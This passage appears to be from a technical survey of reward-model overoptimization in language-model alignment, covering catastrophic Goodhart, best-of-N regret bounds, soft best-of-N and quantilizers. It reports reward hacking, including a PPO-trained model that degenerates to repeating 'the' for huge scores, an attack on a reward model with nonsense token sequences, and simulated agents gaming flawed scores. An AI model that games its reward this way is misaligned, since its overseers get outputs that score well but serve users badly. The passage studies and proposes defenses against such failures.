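To shrink predictions correctly, we need to know how much of their variance is error, and we can't work that out from the predictions alone. In the example with 100 options, the variance of the predictions is 2. It would also be 2 if true utilities had a variance of 0.25 and errors a variance of 1.75. The correct h would then be 0.125, and the winner's true utility would average 0.44, but a developer who assumed equal variances would still expect 1.77. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post that looks back on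 Smith and Winkler's article, notes that the article uses hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from the whole collection of options. This method still requires some separate information about the errors, such as repeated judgements of the same option.

Repeated judgements don't reveal a bias that all annotators share. If we shrink the length-biased scores of the three replies about the jumper (2.0, 2.3 and 2.5) halfway towards their mean, they become 2.13, 2.28 and 2.38, and the padded reply still scores highest. To correct the order, we would have to know that length causes the error and roughly how much it adds to each score.

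Checking a model's accuracy and calibration on past data doesn't rule out such errors either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model of a treatment's effect is accurate and calibrated, the past treatments were assigned at random, and the analysts split their sample. The model predicts that the largest possible treatment is best, but the true benefit of that treatment is zero. Few past cases lie at that end of the range, so the average error is still small and the coverage is still large.

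### Light and heavy tails

Normal errors are also convenient because very large ones are extremely rare. A normal variable exceeds its mean by five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million draws. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, another bell-shaped distribution, does so about once in 600 draws. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, and otherwise light-tailed. The lognormal distribution and distributions with power-law tails are heavy-tailed.

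The tail matters because searching among more options brings rarer errors into play. Compare the normal errors above with a reward model that is exactly right about 999 options in 1,000 but gives the rest enormous positive errors. Suppose these errors vary so much in size that the largest one decides the choice whenever any are present. The average true utility of the winner is then as follows:

| Number of options | Normal errors | Rare enormous errors | Perfect information |
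|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 | 3.85 |

With 100 options, the model with rare errors is better, because 90% of the time no option has an enormous error. With 10,000 options, at least one almost always does, and because the error is unrelated to the option's quality, the winner is no better than a random pick. A developer who compared the two models on 100 options would therefore choose the wrong one for a larger search. With normally distributed errors, more search always helps, but slowly. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the top score then grows only in proportion to the square root of log N, where N is the number of options.

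Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. They write a predicted utility as the sum of the true utility and an independent error, and ask what the average true utility is among options that score above a threshold t. As t rises, it depends on which distribution has the heavier tail:

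- If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of the true utility is sufficiently lighter, the average true utility falls back to that of an option picked at random.
- If the error's tail is light enough that the chance of exceeding t + 1, divided by the chance of exceeding t, goes to zero, the average true utility grows without limit, provided that true utility itself has no upper limit.

To see why, note that an option with true utility v scores above a threshold t when its error exceeds t − v. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³, which is a heavy tail. For a threshold of 100, an option worth 2 is only about 6% more likely to pass than one worth 0, since (100/98)³ ≈ 1.06. As the threshold rises, this advantage disappears, and passing is no longer evidence of quality. With standard normal errors and a threshold of 10, an option worth 1 is about 15,000 times more likely to pass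 than one worth 0. This ratio grows with the threshold, so good options make up a growing share of those that pass. The full proof for heavy tails must also show that options with very high true utility are too rare to affect the average, so it requires utility to have a lighter tail than the error.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated picking the option with the highest prediction from up to 65,536 options. With normal errors, the true utility of the chosen option kept rising as the number of options grew. With lognormal or t-distributed errors, it began to fall after between 100 and 1,000 options in five of the six combinations, and after a much larger number in the sixth. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is too heavy for a finite mean, true utility hardly rose at any number of options. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026)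 applies similar reasoning to questions with definite answers, where success depends on how the upper tails of the scores for right and wrong answers compare.

### High scores close to the baseline

Developers usually try to prevent such failures by keeping the trained language model close to a baseline policy. They most often measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the baseline and q for the new policy, as before, the divergence is

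KL = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

Coverage C is the new policy's average of the ratio q/p, and KL is its average of the logarithm of that ratio. KL is zero if the policies are identical and positive otherwise. If the new policy always gives one reply that the baseline gives 1% of the time, C is 100 but KL is only log 100 ≈ 4.6. Because of the logarithm, a policy can make a very rare reply vastly more common without raising KL much, as long as the reply remains fairly rare.

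Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores of the baseline's replies are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. The proof constructs such a policy. It raises the total probability of replies scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and scales down the other replies evenly. Replies above the threshold score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average. The cost in KL is at most about

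(c/t) × log(1/P), where P is the baseline's probability of exceeding t.

The penalty goes to zero as t rises if the tail is heavy, because log(1/P) then grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t. With an exponential tail, log(1/P) grows in proportion to t, so the penalty doesn't go to zero.

Suppose the baseline's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, and let c be 10. The average score above t is then 1.5t, so each of the following policies raises the average score by about 15:

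| Threshold t | Share of replies above t under the new policy | KL | Coverage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10 million |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1 billion |

If true utility is light-tailed, it can't improve much when the KL is small. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average can rise by at most √(2 × KL), or about 0.07 in the second row. The average score has risen by 15, so nearly all of the increase is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. It applies to language models because a reply's score depends only on the finished text, so any reweighting of whole replies corresponds to some way of choosing the next word. The coverage column suggests that a penalty on large probability ratios would detect these policies, which is one reason to consider penalties other than KL.

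Light-tailed, independent errors are far less damaging. The policy that maximizes average score minus κ times the KL divergence from the baseline multiplies each baseline probability by exp(û/κ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Since û is u plus an error e, this factor is exp(u/κ) × exp(e/κ). If u and e are independent and the averages of both factors are finite, the error's factor cancels in the rescaling, and the true utilities have the same distribution as they would with an error-free reward model at the same κ. The average true utility therefore keeps rising as κ falls towards zero, without limit if utility is unbounded. In the normal example, κ = 1 raises the average score by 2 and the average true utility by 1, at a KL of 1. With perfect predictions, the same KL would have raised the average true utility by 1.41.

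The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies exist close to the baseline, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty weight, training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence, in which case true utility may still improve. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. To test this, they trained a small language model with PPO and a KL target of 0.5, and added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often a reply contained the word "the". At first the model wrote reasonable text with a few extra uses of the word, but later it wrote mostly "the", with scores above a billion.

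### Errors that depend on quality

The reassuring results for light-tailed errors require errors to be independent of true utility, although the constructions of high-scoring policies near the baseline do not. Kwa and colleagues accept that real errors probably violate this assumption, and they show that it is not enough for errors to be light-tailed and average zero at every level of true utility. In their counterexample, true utility is standard normal. Options with a true utility between −1 and 1 have normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the reward model scores all other options perfectly. A correctly scored option can exceed 10 only if its true utility does, which happens about once in 10²³ draws. An option with a true utility of nearly 1 needs an error of just over 9, which happens about once in 300,000. Almost all extreme scores therefore belong to mediocre options.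 The paper says the average true utility of options above the threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises, but the calculation actually gives 1, because options near the top of the mediocre range pass the threshold most often. With either limit, selecting harder eventually stops improving average true utility.

Dependence between the error and true utility can also make selection harmful rather than useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization brings no benefit, from a strong form, in which it reduces true utility. They trace the difference to the tail of the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and gives an example in which large errors tend to occur on options with low true utility. Selection then drives true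 utility towards zero, its lowest possible value, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. The tail alone is therefore not enough to predict the result.

### Tests of real reward models

We can't observe a reward model's errors directly, but we can look at the distribution of its scores. If the scores are light-tailed, the errors probably are too, since heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. A 1.4-billion-parameter model gave roughly normally distributed scores to 30,000 random strings of tokens (word fragments). Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave ambiguous results on random strings but roughly normal scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model.

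They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually high. The best one was so improbable under the chat model that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Catastrophic Goodhart requires enormous gains in score with little KL divergence. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, as they acknowledge.

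Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that newer, commonly used open reward models also often look light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising the size of each score to a high power and keeping its sign. This does not change the order of the replies, so it could not affect the plug-in rule, but it does affect training on average scores. As training with a KL penalty moved the policy further from the baseline, the transformed score rose, while the score from a stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed.

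In a less reassuring test, the same paper trained a small language model to attack the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the conventional reward model that did well on the benchmarks above. The attacker fed token sequences directly into the reward model, without the user's prompt, so it could exploit sequences that make no sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's scores for the decoded text first rose and then fell. This shows that optimization can find extreme scores that ordinary sampling misses. It doesn't show that the baseline's own scores are heavy-tailed, and a deployed system would normally include the prompt.

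Estimates of tails are also unreliable. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated the tail index of a toxicity classifier's scores. This index is positive for power-law tails and zero for exponential ones. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The scores, which lie between 0 and 1, also seemed to have very heavy tails, with indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, but after Zhou converted them to log-odds, the indices were close to zero or slightly negative. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable in the way his procedure requires. Even a reliable index of zero would not rule out tails heavy enough for the theorem, because the lognormal distribution has such tails and an index of zero.

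There is therefore little evidence that heavy-tailed errors explain the failures developers already see. Earlier experiments found that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers true performance, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true utility, though they allow that a better search might reveal heavy tails.

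### Bounded scores

One objection to the theorem is that real scores are bounded, and a bounded distribution can't be heavy-tailed. A language model with a limited reply length can write only finitely many replies, so one of them has the highest score. Kwa and colleagues accept this, but they count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it follows a heavy-tailed pattern up to sufficiently large values. For example, the last row of the table of policies requires scores in the tens of millions, but not infinite scores.

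A developer can strengthen the reply by clipping scores to a narrow range. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between a policy's average score and the baseline's to at most √(KL/2). With a KL of 0.02, the difference is at most 0.1, so a tiny divergence can't produce an enormous average score. Kwa and colleagues agree that bounded rewards prevent catastrophic Goodhart, and mention that rewards are routinely clipped to between −1 and 1 when training agents on Atari games. But clipping can also remove real differences. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, for instance, could receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

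Clipping also does little for the plug-in rule. If we cap scores at 4 for the reward model with rare enormous errors, the chance that at least one of 1,000 options has such an error is still 63%. That option now scores exactly 4, which hardly any correctly scored option reaches, so it still wins. The winner's average true utility stays close to 1.19, compared with 3.24 under perfect information.

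*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) found this kind of failure in practice with scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The paper used four reward models to choose among up to 1,024 candidate answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy typically rose and then fell, even though the winning scores kept rising. The paper also reports that tail heaviness varies widely from prompt to prompt, but on its bounded scale a heavy tail means that many answers score close to the maximum. This differs from the property in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, so these estimates don't show whether the theorem applies.

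## Best-of-N search: how much average error it can stand

Best-of-N applies the plug-in rule to a random sample. A developer draws N candidates from the baseline policy, scores them with a reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. The developer controls how much to search by choosing N. With N = 1, best-of-N is the same as sampling from the baseline, and as N grows it approaches the plug-in rule over everything the baseline could write.

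Take again the reward model that overrates only the padded reply about the jumper, and suppose the baseline writes the brief reply 20% of the time, the stepwise reply 79% of the time and the padded reply 1% of the time. Best-of-N returns the padded reply if it is among the candidates, and otherwise the brief reply if that is among them. On average, the chosen reply then has these utilities:

| Candidates N | Predicted utility | True utility |
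|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 1.77 | 1.71 |
| 9 | 1.98 | 1.81 |
| 30 | 2.13 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 2.32 | 1.05 |
| 300 | 2.48 | 0.57 |

Adding candidates helps at first because it makes the brief reply more likely to be among them, and with nine candidates that chance is already 87%. Further draws mainly raise the chance of drawing the padded reply, from 9% with nine candidates to 63% with 100. The predicted utility keeps rising as candidates are added, so a developer who looks only at the scores can't tell when to stop.

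### A limit for every method

Huang and colleagues study this trade-off in a simple framework. A method may draw replies to a question from the baseline, and it receives each reply's predicted utility and probability under the baseline. The number of draws measures how much computation the method uses. As before, ε² is the mean squared error over the baseline's replies. C is now the coverage of the comparator, the policy we would like to match and against which we measure regret.

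To prove the lower bound introduced above, a regret of at least ¼√(C·ε²) in some case for every method, they let the reward model give every reply a score of 0. The method then learns nothing about quality, and it ends up with some policy q̂. An opponent who knows q̂ chooses the true utilities and the comparator:

- If q̂ has a coverage above C/8, the opponent makes the baseline the comparator and gives low utility to the replies that q̂ has made more common.
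- If q̂ has stayed closer to the baseline, the opponent picks a comparator with a coverage between C/2 and C and gives high utility to the replies it favours.

In both cases, the opponent can choose utilities that make the regret ε × √(Σ(q − q̂)²/p), where q is the comparator and p the baseline. This regret is at least ¼√(C·ε²). A method can therefore incur this regret by moving away from the baseline or by staying near it. The construction allows any real-valued true utilities, whereas the guarantees below assume they lie between 0 and some maximum R.

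### The guarantee for best-of-N

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most a constant times

R·C·log(R/ε)/N + √(N·ε²),

provided that N is at least a constant times C·log(R/ε).

The second term is the loss from relying on the scores. The coverage of best-of-N is at most N, as we saw for 16 draws, because the chance of drawing reply x at least once is at most N·p(x). The average error on the returned reply is then at most √(N·ε²) by the coverage inequality.

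The first term is the loss from having too few candidates. Someone who knew the comparator q could try to imitate it with the same N candidates by rejection sampling. She would go through them in order and accept reply x with probability q(x)/(M·p(x)), or with certainty if this exceeds 1, for some number M. This can fail in two ways. First, each candidate has roughly a 1 in M chance of acceptance, so she rejects all N with probability about exp(−N/M). Second, she too rarely returns replies that q makes more than M times as likely as the baseline does. Since C is the average of q/p under q, these replies have total probability at most C/M under q.

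If we set M to N/log(R/ε), the chance of rejecting everything is about ε/R, and the shortfall is at most C·log(R/ε)/N. Either failure loses at most R when it happens, so together they contribute the first term plus a negligible ε. Best-of-N takes the highest score among the same candidates, so its predicted utility is at least that of her choice. Predicted and true utility can differ by up to √(N·ε²) for best-of-N and by an amount of order √(C·ε²) for her choice, which is smaller because N exceeds C.

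As N grows, the first term falls in proportion to 1/N and the second rises in proportion to √N. If we take R = 1 and ignore the logarithm, the terms are C/N and ε√N. They are equal when N = (C/ε)^(2/3), and each is then (C·ε²)^(1/3). At this N, the regret bound shrinks as ε^(2/3), compared with ε in the lower bound. Cutting the prediction error to one-eighth cuts the best-of-N bound only to a quarter.

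Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01, C = 16, and all the unknown constants equal 1. The logarithm is then log 100 ≈ 4.6.

| Candidates N | Cost of too few candidates | Cost of trusting the scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 380 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 600 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The terms are equal, at 0.19 each, with about 380 candidates. Their sum is lowest at about 600 candidates but hardly changes between 380 and 1,000. With 10,000 candidates, the bound guarantees nothing because regret can never exceed 1. The best possible rate, √(C·ε²), is only 0.04. The gap is relatively wider with a more accurate reward model. At ε = 0.001, each term is about 0.05 when the two are equal, while the best possible rate is 0.004.

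### Why the exponent cannot be improved

Huang and colleagues also prove that for every N, there is a case where best-of-N has regret of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Two examples show why.

In the first example, the developer draws too few candidates. Only one reply is useful, and it is worth 1. The baseline gives it 0.01% of the time and the comparator 1% of the time, so the comparator's coverage is only about 2. The useful reply appears among 50 candidates only 0.5% of the time, so the regret is 0.005 even with a perfect reward model. For any other N, adjusting the two frequencies in the same way gives a regret of 1/(4N).

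In the second case, the developer draws too many candidates. The baseline writes a poor reply one time in N, and its other replies are all equally good and correctly scored. The poor reply is ε√N worse than the others but scores slightly higher, so its squared error is about N·ε². Since only 1/N of replies are poor, the mean squared error is about ε², as required. The poor reply appears among N candidates with a probability of about 63%, and best-of-N then chooses it, so the regret is about 0.63 × ε√N.

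When N is below ε^(−2/3), 1/N is larger than ε^(2/3), and when N is above ε^(−2/3), ε√N is larger than ε^(2/3). So for any N, the loss in one of the two examples is at least a fixed multiple of ε^(2/3).

The second example depends on all the error being in one rare reply with a top score. More search always helped with the independent normal errors of the previous section, so a developer whose reward model has errors like these can search much further than the bound suggests. But she can't tell from the mean squared error alone which kind of errors her model has.

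The underlying difficulty is that N sets both how widely we search and how far we can move from the baseline. The pessimistic algorithm in the same paper, which the next section describes, uses a separate setting for each and reaches the rate of √(C·ε²).

### When best-of-N is nearly optimal

The guarantee improves if we limit the largest ratio q(x)/p(x) instead of its average under q. Huang and colleagues call this uniform coverage, and we write it C∞. If we set M to C∞ in the rejection-sampling argument, the imitator no longer returns too few of any reply. She fails only by rejecting everything, and the bound becomes

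R·exp(−N/C∞) + √(N·ε²).

The first term now falls exponentially in N, so a much smaller N is enough. With N = C∞·log(R/ε), the regret is of order √(C∞·ε²·log(R/ε)), which shrinks almost in proportion to ε. If C∞ is 16 in the worked example, the developer needs about 74 candidates, and the bound is about 0.10 instead of 0.37.

C∞ can be far larger than C. In the example with the rare useful reply, C is about 2, but the comparator makes that reply 100 times as likely, so C∞ is 100. The two are equal when every answer is either right or wrong and the comparator is the baseline restricted to right answers. If one answer in 16 is right, the comparator makes every right answer 16 times as likely, and both measures are 16. We should therefore expect best-of-N to do well on mathematics questions marked only by their final answer. The guarantee is weaker for essays or proofs, where quality varies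 by degree.

### Measured curves

The best-known curves of true against predicted reward come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). According to the summary in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), selecting by true reward gave an improvement proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the baseline, while optimizing a learned reward too far could make replies worse. The KL divergence of best-of-N is at most log N − 1 + 1/N. This bound is about 4.9 for 380 candidates and 8.0 for 8,192, so a large increase in search can look like a modest move away from the baseline.

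Huang and colleagues provide more recent measurements. They drew about 20,000 replies to each question from several language models and resampled them to simulate best-of-N. The questions included about 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 512 harder ones from MATH. The following table gives the change in accuracy with 8,192 candidates, as a percentage of the accuracy of a single draw, for reward models with between 1.4 and 8 billion parameters:

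| Language model and task | OASST, 1.4 billion | Gemma-RM, 2 billion | Llama-RM, 3 billion | ArmoRM, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20.1 | +47.5 | +133.1 | +102.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |

The standard errors are about 1 to 2 points on GSM8K and 4 to 12 on MATH. With OASST, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell, and with 8,192 candidates all four language models in the paper's GSM8K results did worse than with a single draw. With the better reward models, large gains remained, and in some combinations accuracy rose throughout. But Llama-RM gave bigger gains on MATH than the largest reward model did.

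To see why some curves never declined, the paper examined all the answers that one language model gave to a single GSM8K problem. ArmoRM gave its highest scores to correct answers, so with enough candidates best-of-N would always choose a correct one. The paper also tested 128 open-ended questions, where its theory predicts that best-of-N will do worse, but the results were too noisy to tell the methods apart.

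*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways true reward can change as N grows: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The last can happen if a reward model overrates a common kind of bad reply but gives its highest scores to rare, excellent ones. Best-of-N then picks the bad replies when N is small and the excellent ones when N is large. A developer who tests only small values of N could therefore stop increasing N too soon as well as too late.

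When the curve rises and then falls, the paper calls its peak the hacking threshold. A developer can estimate this threshold on average by checking the quality of chosen replies at several values of N. But it varies from question to question, and Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know for each one.

### Counting wins instead of utility

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether expected utility is the right goal. Doubling every score changes the mean squared error but not the reply that best-of-N chooses, and developers who train on comparisons never observe utilities directly. Sriraman and Block therefore measure success by the win rate, which is the chance that the chosen reply is better than a random baseline reply, counting ties as half a win. They measure error by the share w of pairs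 of baseline replies that the reward model ranks wrongly.

Judged by win rate, best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. If we ignore logarithms and constants, its regret is at most N·w + C/N. The two terms balance at N = √(C/w), where each is √(C·w). Sriraman and Block prove a lower bound for every method that draws and scores candidates, and it has nearly the same form as their guarantee for best-of-N. Best-of-N does better here because a disastrous reply counts as only one lost comparison. The earlier cases where it was suboptimal depend on rare replies with extreme utilities, which have little effect on the win rate.

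The guarantee still requires extremely high ranking accuracy. With C = 16 and 98% accuracy, each term is √(16 × 0.02) ≈ 0.57, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The reward model would need to rank 99.99% of the baseline's pairs correctly to bring each term down to 0.04.

Best-of-N can also have a good win rate and still do serious harm. In the jumper example with 30 candidates, it wins 67% of comparisons with a random baseline reply. But its average true utility is 1.61, hardly better than the baseline's 1.59, because it recommends hot water 26% of the time. The right measure depends on whether a very bad reply matters more than a slightly bad one.

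Even by win rate, best-of-N can get worse when N is too large. To limit this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N candidates, keeping the N/M with the highest scores, and returning one of these at random. No reply can then become much more than M times as likely as under the baseline, however large N is. If we draw 900 candidates in the jumper example and choose randomly among the top 100, about nine of the 100 will be padded and the rest brief, so the average true utility is about 1.87. Choosing the highest-scoring of the 900 would nearly always return a padded reply. The developer still has to choose M. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the dominant method where such protection isn't needed.

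### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N also chooses randomly among the candidates, but those with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. It returns candidate x with probability proportional to exp(û(x)/κ). As κ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary, or hard, best-of-N, and when κ is very large it amounts to a single draw from the baseline.

Aminian and colleagues prove that if scores lie between 0 and R, the KL divergence from the baseline is at most

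log(N / (1 + (N − 1)·exp(−R/κ))).

This never exceeds R/κ, however many candidates we draw. With unlimited candidates, the method approaches the best policy under a KL penalty of weight κ, from the previous section. In the jumper example with κ = 0.5, its average true utility is then 1.64, compared with 0.57 for hard best-of-N with 300 candidates and 1.81 with nine. Softening limits the harm from drawing too many candidates, but it also makes less use of the correct scores.

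The paper compares the two versions through upper bounds on their regret. With unlimited candidates, the bound for the hard version is

(largest error) × (√A + √B),

where 1/A is the baseline's probability of writing a reply with the highest score, and 1/B is its probability of writing one of the truly best replies. The bound for the soft version replaces the largest error with a weighted average that lies between the root-mean-square error and the largest one, and adds κ·log B as the cost of choosing randomly. The soft bound is therefore lower when

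(largest error − averaged error) × (√A + √B) > κ·log B.

This happens when a few errors are much larger than the rest. If the predictions are perfect, the left side is zero and the hard version has the better bound.

But a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee lower regret, and these bounds can be very loose. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a reply that the baseline writes 1% of the time is worth 0.5 but gets the highest score, 1. The reward model scores all other replies correctly, and the best of them, which make up one-sixteenth of the baseline's replies, are worth 0.99. With unlimited candidates, hard best-of-N loses 0.49. Its bound is 0.5 × (10 + 4) = 7, and the bound for the soft version with κ = 0.1 is about 1.7. Regret can't exceed 1, so neither bound rules anything out. For the hard version, even the simple 2ε bound with the largest error gives 1.

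Aminian and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a language model with one billion parameters answered questions designed to provoke harmful replies. A strong and a weak reward model each chose among the answers, and another language model judged their true quality. With the weak reward model, quality fell when N was large, and softening reduced the decline. This agrees with the jumper example, but the experiment covers only one small language model, and no people judged the answers.

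## Rules that stay close to a trusted baseline

With 300 candidates in the jumper example, best-of-N gives the user the hot-water reply 95% of the time, although the baseline writes it only 1% of the time. Other rules limit the damage from a wrong prediction by capping how much more likely an option can become, penalizing coverage, or lowering the scores of options whose predictions are uncertain.

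### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a decision rule called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of her work, describes it as a compromise between imitating people and maximizing expected utility. The rule ranks options by predicted utility, keeps the top-ranked options that make up a fraction q of the baseline's probability, and draws one of them at random. With q = 1 it matches the baseline, and as q approaches zero it becomes the plug-in rule over everything the baseline could produce.

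Let p(x) be the baseline's probability of option x and p′(x) the new policy's. A quantilizer never makes p′(x) larger than p(x)/q. Options above the cut-off get exactly p(x)/q and options below it get nothing. If an option straddles the cut-off, it gets whatever probability is left, which is less than p(x)/q. Now let c(x) be any harm that is never negative. Its average under the quantilizer is

Σ p′(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(x)c(x),

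so the expected harm grows at most 1/q-fold. If the baseline chooses some type of option once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 1% chooses it at most once in 100 times. We don't need to know which options are harmful, or why the reward model overrates them.

In the jumper example with q = 10%, the top tenth of the baseline's probability contains all the padded replies (1%) and some of the brief ones (9%). The quantilizer therefore recommends hot water 10% of the time. Its average true utility is 1.85, slightly higher than the 1.81 of best-of-N with nine candidates.

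No other rule with the same guarantee has a higher predicted utility than a quantilizer. If a rule gave some option x a probability above p(x)/q, the expected value of a harm caused only by x would grow by more than a factor of 1/q. Every rule with the guarantee must therefore keep the probability of each option x at or below p(x)/q. Within that limit, a rule maximizes predicted utility by giving the highest-scoring options as much probability as allowed until the total reaches 1, as a quantilizer does.

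The quantilizer's regret against the best policy that respects the cap is at most 2ε/√q. Under any such policy, including the quantilizer, no option is more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline, so the policy's coverage is at most 1/q and the average error on its choices is at most ε/√q. None of these policies has a higher predicted utility than the quantilizer, so the best one's true utility can exceed the quantilizer's by at most the sum of their two errors. With ε = 0.01 and q = 1/16, the bound is 0.08.

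### What the baseline must be like

A quantilizer can multiply the baseline's expected harm by up to 1/q, so the baseline has to be safe by a wide margin. If the baseline does something disastrous 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 1% may do it every time. The same limit applies to good options. With q = 1%, an excellent reply that the baseline writes once in 10,000 times can appear at most once in 100.

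Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out which errors the guarantee covers. Suppose the reward model overrates the baseline's options by at most k on average and never underrates any option by more than c. The amount of overrating plus c is then never negative, so we can treat it as a harm. Its average under the quantilizer is at most (k + c)/q, and subtracting c again gives

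average true utility ≥ average predicted utility − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

The last term matters when the reward model's errors cancel out across the baseline. Suppose the model overrates 10% of the baseline's options by 9 and underrates the other 90% by 1, so that k is zero. If the overrated options score highest, a quantilizer with q = 10% picks only these and does 9 worse than predicted, which is exactly the shortfall the bound allows. MIRI mentions the same difficulty for baselines whose ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

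Carey shows that if the reward model can both overrate and underrate individual options without limit, only the baseline (the quantilizer with q = 1) has any guarantee. If overrating is limited but underrating is not, either the plug-in rule or the baseline has the best guarantee, never a quantilizer in between. Limiting the mean squared error avoids these problems because it restricts errors in both directions.

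Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, using human demonstrations as the baseline. The score for a hopping robot rewarded leaning forward, but the aim was to stay upright and travel. The score for a car rewarded being far to the right, but the aim was to reach the finish quickly. A pinball player could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Agents trained only to maximize the flawed score exploited it in all three tasks and did badly at the intended task.

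The quantilizers did better than those agents, but only one, with q = 1% in the hopping task, clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. One possible reason for these results is that the quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best demonstrations, and a network only approximates the policy in the theorem.

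### Repeated use

The 1/q bound applies to one decision. If an assistant has a 1 in 100 chance of doing serious harm each time it is used, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 uses is 63%, compared with 1% for a baseline with a 1 in 10,000 chance per use. The expected number of harms is still only 100 times the baseline's.

The probability of harm can grow much faster when the harm requires a combination of actions. Suppose it requires an unusual action on each of three days, and the baseline takes that action one day in 100. The baseline then causes the harm one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 10% that chooses each day's action separately can take the unusual action one day in ten and cause the harm one time in 1,000. This is a 1,000-fold increase, although q = 10% was supposed to limit the increase to tenfold.

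A developer can restore the limit by ranking whole three-day plans and sampling from the top 10% of them. If she must choose one action at a time, she needs a q of about 46% each day. For 100 decisions, q would have to be about 98%, which leaves hardly any room to improve on the baseline. A quantilizer for a language model should therefore select among whole replies, or whole conversations where possible, rather than among words.

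### A penalty on coverage

A cap treats an option that becomes slightly more likely the same as one that reaches the cap. A chi-squared penalty instead charges more as the probabilities move further from the baseline. Huang and colleagues define the divergence as

χ² = ½ Σ p(x)(p′(x)/p(x) − 1)² = ½(C − 1),

where C is the new policy's coverage. Penalizing it therefore limits the quantity that determines how far an average error can mislead us.

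We choose the policy that maximizes average predicted utility minus κ times this divergence. The solution is

p′(x) = p(x) × max(0, (û(x) − t)/κ),

where the cut-off t makes the probabilities sum to one. Options below the cut-off get nothing, and above it an option's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds t. A KL penalty instead multiplies the baseline probability by a factor proportional to exp(û(x)/κ). With scores between 0 and 1 and κ = 0.1, a KL penalty can make a rare top-scoring reply about 22,000 times as likely as before. A chi-squared penalty can make it at most 11 times as likely.

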